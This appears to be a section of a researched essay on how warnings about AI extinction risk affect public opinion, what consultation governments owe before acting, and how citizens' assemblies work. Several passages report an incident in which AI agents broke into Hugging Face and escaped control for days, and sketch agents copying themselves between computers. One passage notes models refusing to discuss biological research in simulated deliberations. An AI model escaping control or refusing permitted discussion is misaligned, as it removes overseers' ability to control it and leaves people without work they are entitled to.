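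Extinction from AI ought to score high on both, yet few American voters rank AI among their top issues. Psychological distance may explain part of this. A danger feels distant when it seems far off in time or place, likely to affect other people, or unlikely to happen. An AI disaster that killed everyone would kill the reader too, but it would happen in the future, and nothing like it has happened before.

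Fear can also push people away from a message. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who receive a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they judge their efficacy, meaning whether anything would help and whether they could do it. Those who judge it high try to reduce the danger, while those who judge it low try to reduce their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. A smoker who hears about lung cancer can stop smoking, but someone who hears that a company may build a machine that kills everyone has no such direct remedy.

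Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested ideas like Witte's in a 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which typically puts the average person who got the message above about 61% of those who didn't. Messages worked better when they included advice on what to do, as Witte would expect, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Many of the studies were about actions individuals can take, often for their own health, so the result may not apply to a danger that mainly companies and governments can reduce.

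### Do warnings change what people believe?

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, surveyed people in the United States and the Netherlands. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

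The study had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question just before and just after a warning can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. The campaigners also reported that awareness rose in 40% of participants, but they counted every higher answer as a success and every lower one as no effect. That method would have produced many successes even if people's second answers had differed slightly at random.

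Political scientists at the University of Zurich later ran a much stronger test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups afterwards should come from the headlines.

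The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to about one reader in four raising their rating by one point. The change is small, but people read only five headlines.

A whole evening on the subject had a similar effect. At the Harvard event with Nate Soares, the audience heard a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

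The 20-point rise in the median makes the change in people's answers look larger than it was. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis used the middle of each range, so the median could only stay at 50% or jump to 70%. A few people near the middle of the group could cause that jump. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 61% of participants didn't change their answer. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and nobody knows whether they left unconvinced. The question also asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a high answer was not a forecast of what would happen if governments stepped in.

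The emotional tone of a warning may also affect how people respond. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, one read a hopeful article about efforts to prevent it, one read a mixture, and a control group read no article. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause the most, though readers found it less credible than the hopeful article.

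All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful one, but the differences between the three could have been due to chance. Support depended more on whether people thought regulation would work than on how afraid they were, which fits Witte's account. Johanna urges caution because this was a first study and it tested too many things at once. With only one article for each tone, some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

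### Jobs first, extinction last

An extinction warning may change people's beliefs a little, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should not lead with it. They work for organisations that want stronger AI policy, and they take extinction risk seriously. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

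Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. People saw each message about three times on average, in different combinations. Messages about jobs came first overall, messages about children did almost as well, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

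Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast anything that keeps doubling will grow, and they engage more with things that touch their own lives. All three are plausible, but the ranking didn't test any of them. Fear of nuclear war seems to count against the first, because it brought huge crowds onto the streets of London in the early 1980s. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then had seen bombed cities, in pictures or in person, so the danger was not abstract.

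A forced ranking stops people from calling everything important, but it shows only how the messages compare with each other. Suppose that in one town, 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50% after reading about extinction, while in another town the figures are 6% and 1%. Jobs would rank first in both towns, even though the extinction message would work well in the first and hardly at all in the second.

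The ranking also doesn't measure belief or action. Someone could be quite sure that AI threatens humanity and still find a message about children more compelling, and nobody had to write to a politician or give up an evening. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who care deeply about jobs rarely connect the danger to politics, and often think it's up to them to retrain. The winning message may therefore be the one that people treat as a private worry.

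Responses also depend on what people are asked. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that when people rated a list of reasons for not developing advanced AI, the top two were extinction and AI replacing people. That question was about the kind of system that could plausibly cause extinction, whereas the message test was about AI risks in general. Both results can be true, since extinction may be a strong argument against superintelligence but a weak way to get people interested in AI.

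A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

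This account deserves some caution because it is secondhand and the post gets one of Trippenbach and colleagues' three explanations wrong. But the trial supports the finding that extinction motivates people least. It doesn't support putting jobs first, since the environment, which was not among the six American themes, did much better than jobs.

The post also contrasts a London march against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people in February 2026, with a petition with more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition is easier than marching and the residents had a specific building to stop.

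### After the Hugging Face breach

The American ranking took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the British trial four months before. Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations for their result suggest that it could change. They point out that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Before July 2026, a campaigner who warned of AI systems escaping human control had no comparable event to describe.

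Focus groups from that summer suggest the breach made a difference. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they react to each part. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. This argument convinced liberals fairly well, but not conservatives.

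In August, the researchers replaced the three executives with a simple account of the breach. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. What had sounded speculative in July now seemed real, and Engagious says the change had a sizeable effect.

That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain loss of control, but it didn't come from an experiment. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding a line admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the breach may not be the only reason for the improvement. And people in a focus group listen to the whole story, while a voter scrolling through a phone may not.

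Extinction might still come last in a new ranking. Engagious found that a message works best if it begins with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before turning to the breach and catastrophe. In the October 2026 ABC News poll, extinction was still the risk that the fewest people rated as high. The breach also involved losing control for only a few days, so it may have strengthened messages about escaped AI systems without strengthening messages about everyone dying.

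### Stories that bring a danger closer

Campaigners can't wait for an accident before every warning, so some researchers have tried using stories in place of experience. Two recent tests of this approach dealt with other risks.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. Participants answer questions about themselves, then the program writes an opening and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, one group used the program to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, that group wrote about an attack on satellites that disrupted daily life. For comparison, some people read an expert's short story on the same topic, and others used the program to write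 about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The table shows how far the personal stories moved people, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Closeness, compared with vignette | Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | Policy attitudes, compared with vignette | Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
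| Satellite attacks | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding divides people more. The effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. AI extinction is unfamiliar, like satellite attacks, but it is becoming more political, so it's hard to say which topic it would resemble.

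The second test, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), gave 1,654 American parents one of three descriptions of the climate in 2050: a factual report, a letter from an imaginary person living in 2050, or a letter that appeared to come from their own grown-up child. Each described one future with strong climate policies and one without. Parents who read either letter felt more concern for future generations than those who read the report, but they supported climate policies no more. They were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but that difference could easily be chance.

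The analysis included only parents who had opened both descriptions, and more parents dropped out of the letter groups than out of the report group. If the parents who stayed in the letter groups were keener, the dropout should have made the letters look more effective than they were, so it doesn't explain the disappointing result.

Most American parents have heard about climate change for years and have probably made up their minds. Far fewer have settled views on AI, so a story could sway them more, as it did with satellites. That should worry people who care about accuracy, because imagining a satellite attack in detail teaches participants nothing about how likely one is. The same program could just as well help people imagine a disease that AI would have cured if a pause hadn't delayed it.

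### Panic and fatalism

None of these experiments produced anything like panic, which officials often say they want to avoid when they keep quiet about a danger. After reading the most frightening article in Johanna's study, about nine in ten people still rated the risk below the top of the scale. Polls don't suggest panic either, since hardly any of the American voters who expect AI to end humanity treat it as a priority. Surveys can't show how people would behave in an actual emergency, such as a sudden shutdown of payment systems, but people usually seem to respond with indifference to warnings about a danger that may be years away.

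Fatalism is the more realistic worry. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The researchers calculated that the data on safety testing were about 37 times more likely if readers' views had changed than if they had not. The result was inconclusive for readers' views on whether people might lose control of AI.

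The finding about testing is less solid than that ratio suggests. Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions about safety testing before the reading and a different set afterwards, always in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set more doubtfully, confidence would have seemed to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The result about AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because that question was the same both times.

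Someone who loses faith in tests' ability to catch a dangerous model might switch from supporting audits to supporting a ban, rather than give up. In the climate study, however, both kinds of letter made a good future seem less likely, even though each letter described one. Some liberals in Engagious's groups also doubted that rules would help, because companies might ignore them or officials might enforce them badly.

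In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. In the Oxford study, fear predicted support for a pause, but telling a researcher that you support one takes almost no effort. Perhaps fear changes what people say they want and anger leads them to act, but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The editors of the journal *Nature* are among the critics who call talk of extinction a distraction. They told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such narratives unconstructive in an editorial cited in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates large risks.

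Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim. If it were true, people who read about catastrophe would have become less worried about bias, false information and job losses. The table compares those readers' ratings of present harms with the control group's.

| Rating of AI's present harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
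| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is in the direction the critics predicted. In May, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Even if all 69 predictions they registered across the three experiments had been wrong, two or three would probably have looked right by chance. When they repeated the measurement in June with more people, the drop disappeared.

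People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

So individuals can worry about both catastrophe and present harms. Institutions may find that harder, because a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe pulls funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. Finding out would require tracking budgets and parliamentary time over several years. The Illinois law shows why the critics might be right, since its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination and lost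 jobs.

### Will it divide the parties?

So far, extinction risk is not a partisan issue in the United States. Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast, though Democrats are more likely to think so. In the message test, the extinction message did badly with almost everyone.

People's reactions seem to depend more on who gives the warning and what remedy is proposed than on the danger itself. Conservatives in the focus groups were unimpressed by technology executives' warnings. They accepted regulation grudgingly and much preferred specific measures, such as a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals accepted the same measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them,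 and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

A half-hour experiment could not show whether extinction risk will become a partisan issue, because partisan splits usually develop when well-known politicians take sides and their supporters follow. Senator Sanders has backed a ban, and President Trump has rejected international control. If more Democrats support a ban and more Republicans reject international control, voters may begin to judge extinction risk by who is talking about it.

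### Is it honest to lead with jobs?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend building public pressure around jobs and children, which they expect to make AI a bigger political issue and so help bring about laws against its gravest risks. One argument for this approach is that people often back the same law for different reasons. A trade unionist and a safety researcher might both back audits, for example. Campaigners who start with jobs may also be sincerely worried about them, and it is considerate to start with what listeners care about.

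People can be misled when a policy doesn't address the worry that led them to support it. A campaigner can honestly tell an office worker that a pause might protect her job for a while, but should add that her employer could still replace her with an existing model. The Illinois audits would not protect her job, so a campaigner who wins her support for them by talking only about employment has misled her, even if everything the campaigner said was true.

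One way to test a framing is to imagine that the listener later learns the campaigner's real reason for supporting the policy. The framing did no harm if she wouldn't mind and would keep supporting the policy, but if she would feel used, the campaigner left out something she needed to know. By Fischhoff's standard, a message should include a policy's purpose whenever knowing it could change people's choices.

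The recommendation to use vivid stories raises a similar problem. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a case like the teenager's suicide leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but still consider these stories relevant to raising AI's profile, however common the harm is. A family's loss can be a good reason to regulate chatbots. But a campaign that knows its audience will overestimate a danger, and relies on that, is doing what it would criticise in an advertiser. Giving the best available figure alongside the story, or saying that nobody has one, would help.

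Campaigners who hide their concern about extinction could also undermine their own goal. People who join a campaign to save jobs may settle for retraining schemes or a tax on AI companies, neither of which would lower the risk of extinction. Opponents would also be eager to reveal that the workers' movement was really about extinction.

Campaigners may not need to hide that they want a law because of extinction risk. In the July focus groups, people supported all six proposed measures, including government tests and incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script that worked best in August still mentioned the threat to humanity, after jobs and children. Extinction may be a poor way to open a conversation with someone who has never thought about it, but campaigners can still give it as their reason before asking for a signature.

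## What must a government explain before it acts, and how can citizens take part?

The law requires less explanation than people might expect. In the United States, Congress could pass a permanent ban on superintelligence without consulting the public. Consultation is required mainly of the agencies that write detailed rules after a law has passed. Whether a government should explain more than the law requires is a moral question, and it matters most when experts dispute the risk or the measure is urgent.

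### What the law requires

American agencies normally make rules through a process called notice and comment, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, often for 30 to 60 days, considers them, and publishes the final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose. If the agency ignores an important objection, a court can strike down the rule. The content of comments matters more than their number, so one good argument can count for more than a million copies of a bad one. This helps when comments are faked. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake.

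An agency can skip this process for "good cause", meaning that following it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must give its reasons, and courts can reject them. In 2021, without asking for comments first, the agency that runs Medicare told hospitals and other facilities it funds to make sure their staff were vaccinated against Covid-19. The Supreme Court accepted the agency's argument that patients needed this protection before the winter flu season, even though officials had taken two months to write the rule. An agency that wanted to halt AI training without consulting anyone would need a similarly specific reason. Evidence that AI agents were attacking outside computers might be enough, but a general belief that AI is dangerous probably wouldn't be.

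English law has no general duty to consult. A duty arises if a statute requires consultation, if the government has promised it or usually does it, or, rarely, if skipping it would be conspicuously unfair. Once a consultation begins, though, it has to be fair. Since a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, courts have tested this with the four Gunning principles:

- The government must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
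- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
- It must give them enough time.
- It must conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides.

Courts enforce these principles. The British government had promised the fullest public consultation before deciding whether to support new nuclear power stations. In 2007, a judge found the consultation seriously flawed, partly because people had received too little information about costs and nuclear waste. The government consulted again and approved new stations in January 2008, about 18 months after its first decision. In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled against a council that had consulted on cutting help with local taxes without mentioning any alternatives. A government that consulted on an AI pause would therefore be wise to mention audits and licensing as alternatives.

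Before writing rules on AI in healthcare, the medicines regulator gathered evidence from 760 people and institutions, and a partner charity held deliberative sessions with the public (MHRA, 2026). The public could have less say over a ban. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants to prohibit the development of very powerful AI, including superintelligence, and to settle the details after a public consultation. Citizens would then comment on how to write the ban after Parliament had decided to have one.

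The European Commission must consult widely before it proposes an EU law. For proposals with significant effects, it normally also publishes an impact assessment, which compares several options, including leaving the law unchanged, and estimates who would gain and lose from each. The Commission can skip consultation in exceptionally urgent cases if it explains why. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a law can be valid without an impact assessment if lawmakers had enough other information.

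| Measure | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | No duty to consult | No duty that courts will enforce | Consultation and usually an impact assessment, except in urgent cases |
| Detailed rules | Notice and comment, unless an exception applies | Gunning principles, if the government must consult or chooses to | Usually four weeks for comments on a draft |
| Emergency order | No consultation; a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it | No consultation; emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most | No consultation; where a law allows immediate rules, they normally lapse within six months |
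| Treaty | No public comment; needs two-thirds of the Senate | No public comment; Parliament has 21 sitting days to object | No general duty to consult; the European Parliament must often consent |

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would set a pause by statute and leave detailed rules to a new department. Congress would not have to consult anyone about the pause, but the department would normally put its rules through public notice and comment. Since the pause would last until those rules are ready, each month of consultation would extend it by a month.

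MIRI proposes an international agreement, and American presidents can make some of these without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Agencies might also skip public notice and comment on rules that implement the agreement, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts foreign affairs. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders to a single company. Such an order is not a general rule, so usually only the company would have a right to be heard.

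### Must a law be justified to everyone it binds?

Many philosophers think governments owe citizens more than this. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that the most basic political decisions should rest on reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. He thought people could appeal to common sense and to science, but only where the scientific conclusions are not controversial.

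In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus presumed that people are free and concluded that anyone who wants to impose a rule must justify it. He argued that a rule is justified only if every reasonable person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule.

AI extinction risk is a hard case for these theories because people who all want humanity to survive still disagree about how likely extinction is. In the earlier example, a two-year pause that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile only to people who put the risk at 0.3% or more. The typical sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who puts it at 0.12%, would have reason to reject the pause. Under Gaus's standard, well-informed sceptics therefore seem able to veto a pause that most people want.

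But that conclusion assumes companies need no justification for building AI. A company that trains a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and someone who puts that risk at 20% could object on the same grounds as the sceptic. The theory can't settle the dispute until people agree whether the pause or the training is the interference.

Rawls's standard is easier to meet, because a government only has to offer reasons that citizens could reasonably accept. The claim that the risk is 20% is too controversial to justify a pause under this standard. But both sides can accept that informed people's estimates differ more than a hundredfold and that nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control, so a government could base a pause on those facts. Sceptics could reply that a government might restrict almost any new technology on such grounds, so this argument supports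 a short pause much better than a permanent ban.

Rawls applied his strictest standard of justification to laws that affect basic rights. A ban on publishing AI research therefore needs a stronger justification than a limit on training runs, because the ban restricts speech, while the limit mostly restricts what companies do with their money.

Other philosophers, including David Enoch, reject this approach. If a law would prevent extinction, it seems strange to abandon it because someone reasonable but mistaken objects. That argument would be convincing if officials knew they were right about AI, but they don't. Even if no moral principle requires them to explain themselves, they have a practical reason to do so, because an objector may have noticed a mistake.

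### When there is no time

A government can't hold a 60-day consultation while an AI agent is copying itself from one computer to another, but it can act first and explain soon afterwards. American workplace law already allows this. If workers face a "grave danger", the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can impose a temporary rule immediately. That rule also serves as a proposal for a permanent one, which the agency is supposed to finish within six months, after the public has commented. Courts can still intervene, as the Supreme Court did in January 2022 when it blocked OSHA's emergency rule on vaccines and testing at large companies.

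Lack of time is a much better excuse for failing to explain an emergency shutdown beforehand than for failing to explain a pause or a ban. Lawmakers have debated pauses for years and would need weeks or months to pass one, so they have time to explain it first.

When officials have to act suddenly, the public needs to know what is law and what is only advice. On 23 March 2020, Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, told people on television to stay at home because of Covid-19. The regulations for England took effect three days later, and Parliament approved them afterwards. They were set to expire after six months, and ministers had to review them every 21 days. These were sensible safeguards, but many people, including some police officers, confused the law with the stricter official advice.

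Research on disaster warnings, much of it by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, suggests that a good warning tells people who is sending it, what the danger is, where it is, what to do and by when. For an AI shutdown, officials could announce that they had ordered one company to switch off a named model because its agents had broken into outside computers. They could tell clinics that use the model for appointments to switch to the telephone, say they didn't yet know whether any personal data had been stolen, and say the next update would come at three o'clock.

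A government should also decide in advance how people can check that a message is genuine, since anyone with the right AI tools can imitate a minister's voice. It needs to be able to correct its own mistakes quickly. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile warning to people's phones and took 38 minutes to send a correction.

### When the evidence is secret or dangerous to publish

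Officials can usually tell the public that a model helped design a biological weapon or broke into a bank without revealing the details that are unsafe to publish. In late 2011, an American advisory board asked two research teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. The public could still learn that such spread was possible and debate whether the research should continue. The board later changed its mind, and journals published both papers in 2012.

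Some evidence has to stay secret, such as the name of an informant. Officials may then exaggerate, because nobody outside the government can check what they say. In 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, the British government published a dossier, based on secret intelligence, about Iraq's weapons. An official review later found that it had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. A government that restricts AI on secret evidence should let independent reviewers with security clearance see all of it, including the reasons for doubt, and publish their view of whether it supports the decision.

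Trade secrets are a much weaker reason to withhold information. Voters need to know what a model did in tests, how often, and whether someone outside the company confirmed it. They don't need to know how the company trains the model, which it may want to keep secret.

### A minimum for urgent measures

The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests using citizens' assemblies to keep emergency action under democratic control. One assembly could help set limits on emergency powers in advance, and another could judge afterwards whether officials had respected them. Assemblies are too slow to work out what went wrong in a technical incident, and the details may be too dangerous to share with them. Together with the legal safeguards already described, these two roles for assemblies may be a minimum standard that most governments could meet.

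| When | What the government explains | What keeps it in check |
|---|---|---|
| Before any emergency | Who can order a shutdown, what would justify one, and which services might stop | Lawmakers set the limits after consulting the public |
| Within a day of acting | What it has ordered and under which law, what people should do, and how sure it is | Independent reviewers see the full evidence |
| Within 30 days | The evidence, apart from details that would help an attacker, and the costs so far | The order lapses unless lawmakers vote to renew it |
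| Within six months | What the measure achieved and what officials got wrong | An outside review, and a normal consultation before any permanent rule |

The 30-day limit comes from Britain's emergency powers law, and the six-month limit comes from OSHA's temporary rules. An expiry date does little if officials can easily renew the measure themselves. American presidents can extend a national emergency by publishing a notice, and they have kept one about Iran in force since 1979. Requiring a new vote each time would make renewal a deliberate decision.

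If lawmakers can't agree by the time an order expires, a company might be free to switch a dangerous model back on before anyone has fixed it. The law could let a court extend the order for one more month if the reviewers confirm that the danger remains.

### Can ordinary people judge the evidence?

The seven untrained residents who judged gene-splicing research in Cambridge give some reason to think the public can follow the arguments if officials explain them well, though some officials may doubt it. More recently, governments and universities have held citizens' assemblies on AI, in which a group chosen by lot to resemble the population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

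The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes a citizens' panel that met over three weekends. The organisers posted 16,200 invitations, and 1,170 people volunteered. A weighted draw selected 60 of them, with extra places for people under 25. Each member received €320, and parents of young children got free childcare. Only three members dropped out.

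Members tried 15 AI applications and questioned guest speakers from universities, business and government. The organisers left out how AI works because they saw the citizens' expertise as social rather than technical. Leaving it out would be a serious mistake for an assembly on extinction risk, because its members would have to understand how people could lose control of a model.

The Belgian panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and people to stay involved throughout important decisions, not just at the end. It also called for global agreements on AI, modelled on the treaty against landmines, which some countries signed first and others joined later. The members recognised that such agreements could slow Europe down and give other powers an advantage, which is one of the main difficulties with an AI pause.

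In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) accuse the organisers of using the panel to win support for policies the EU had already chosen. They observed the sessions and report that the more than 40 experts came largely from academia, consulting and business, and that none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend because they thought members had become too critical of AI. The panel's task was to discuss how AI should develop, so members had no room to ask whether it should be developed at all.

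The panel's own text counts against part of this criticism, since its members objected to a few companies having so much power and wanted the EU to be able to force AI systems off the market. But the point about the panel's task is important, because citizens can't judge a pause if they can't question whether development should continue. The panel also met too late for a consultation on the AI Act under the first Gunning principle, because EU negotiators had agreed on the Act two months before the panel's first weekend.

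The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a Swiss assembly that a university held over four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who answered a survey, 177 volunteered, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted draw. The draw took account of political views and education. Including education helped because volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree. Members heard from AI experts and two members of parliament. They proposed a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by people, and an independent body to audit AI.

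The Swiss members also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves, but none of their proposals dealt directly with AI escaping human control. Yet 63% of people in the survey were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably than at the start. They may have learned more about it, or the speakers may have influenced them, since the centre that organised the assembly works on AI and supplied its main expert. But members rated the organisers as very neutral.

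There is no known assembly chosen by lot to consider catastrophic AI risk, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The Public Assembly on High Risk AI brought together 40 randomly selected Americans online for eight days in October 2023, according to Brookings. Despite its name, it dealt with uses such as healthcare and face recognition, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Public Opinion on AI*. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* lists what another group agreed after studying AI risks for five weeks, starting with data centres' use of energy and water, followed by unemployment.

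### Do governments listen?

So far, assemblies on AI have advised governments but had little power to make them act on the advice. According to Democracy Technologies, most citizens' assemblies, including the Belgian one, advise lawmakers and don't feed directly into legislation. Officials responded to the Belgian panel at a ceremony, and the Swiss assembly was convened by a university, which can't pass laws. After three months, about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, covering AI among other topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said the proposals would inform its work, which doesn't commit it to adopting any of them.

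Governments can commit in advance to respond to citizens' recommendations, as Ireland's did for every recommendation of its citizens' assembly on abortion and other issues. The assembly recommended changing the constitution, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a randomly selected council of 100 Americans choose three "constitutions", documents that guide how an AI model behaves. AI companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts.

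An assembly with real power would have to be more representative than existing ones. If a third of the public sees a high risk of extinction, a panel of 40 should include about 13 people who share that view, but a random draw could easily include as few as 8 or as many as 19. People who are worried about AI may also be more likely to volunteer. The organisers could ask volunteers about extinction risk and use their answers to balance the draw, as the Swiss did with political views. Members should then hear from people who find the risk urgent, people who think it is overstated, and people whom a pause would harm, such as patients waiting for new treatments.

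### Letting AI agents speak for the public

An assembly gives only a few dozen people a say, so some researchers want AI to represent many more. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind.

The 746 American participants divided an imaginary budget among four priorities on an AI topic such as privacy or biological research. Each person did this in three ways, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing imaginary people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in a similar discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget itself.

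On average, people rated the discussion they joined themselves at 7.6 out of 10, the one with a representative at 6.9 and the single model at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues say that the representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly. That figure seems to come from a questionnaire after each process. On the ratings out of 10, the representatives closed only about half of the gap:

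(6.9 − 6.1) ÷ (7.6 − 6.1) = 53%

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had not said anything they wouldn't have said. Some disagreed, including one who felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". The general agreement is encouraging, but nobody independently checked how accurately the agents had represented people.

The researchers also ran thousands of discussions in which AI played both the citizens and their representatives. In one set, having a representative helped only a little: the final budget matched 75% of what a simulated citizen wanted, compared with 69% for groups discussing the same topic without that citizen's agent. Agents had more influence when they spoke later and when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Their influence also depended on which AI model they used. In a real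 consultation, people who knew these tricks or could afford a better model might get more of what they wanted. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

Real people never debated each other in this study, and the only task was to divide a budget, which is much simpler than deciding whether to pause AI. An earlier experiment with open-ended rules wasn't very informative because the simulated citizens were so easy to please that their agents agreed almost immediately.

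Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could one day discuss evidence that a government can't show the public. That might help with dangerous information, but citizens couldn't check what their agents had heard or said. The agents might also refuse to discuss subjects that a debate on catastrophic AI risk would have to cover. In the simulations, 53 discussions failed because models refused to talk about biological research.

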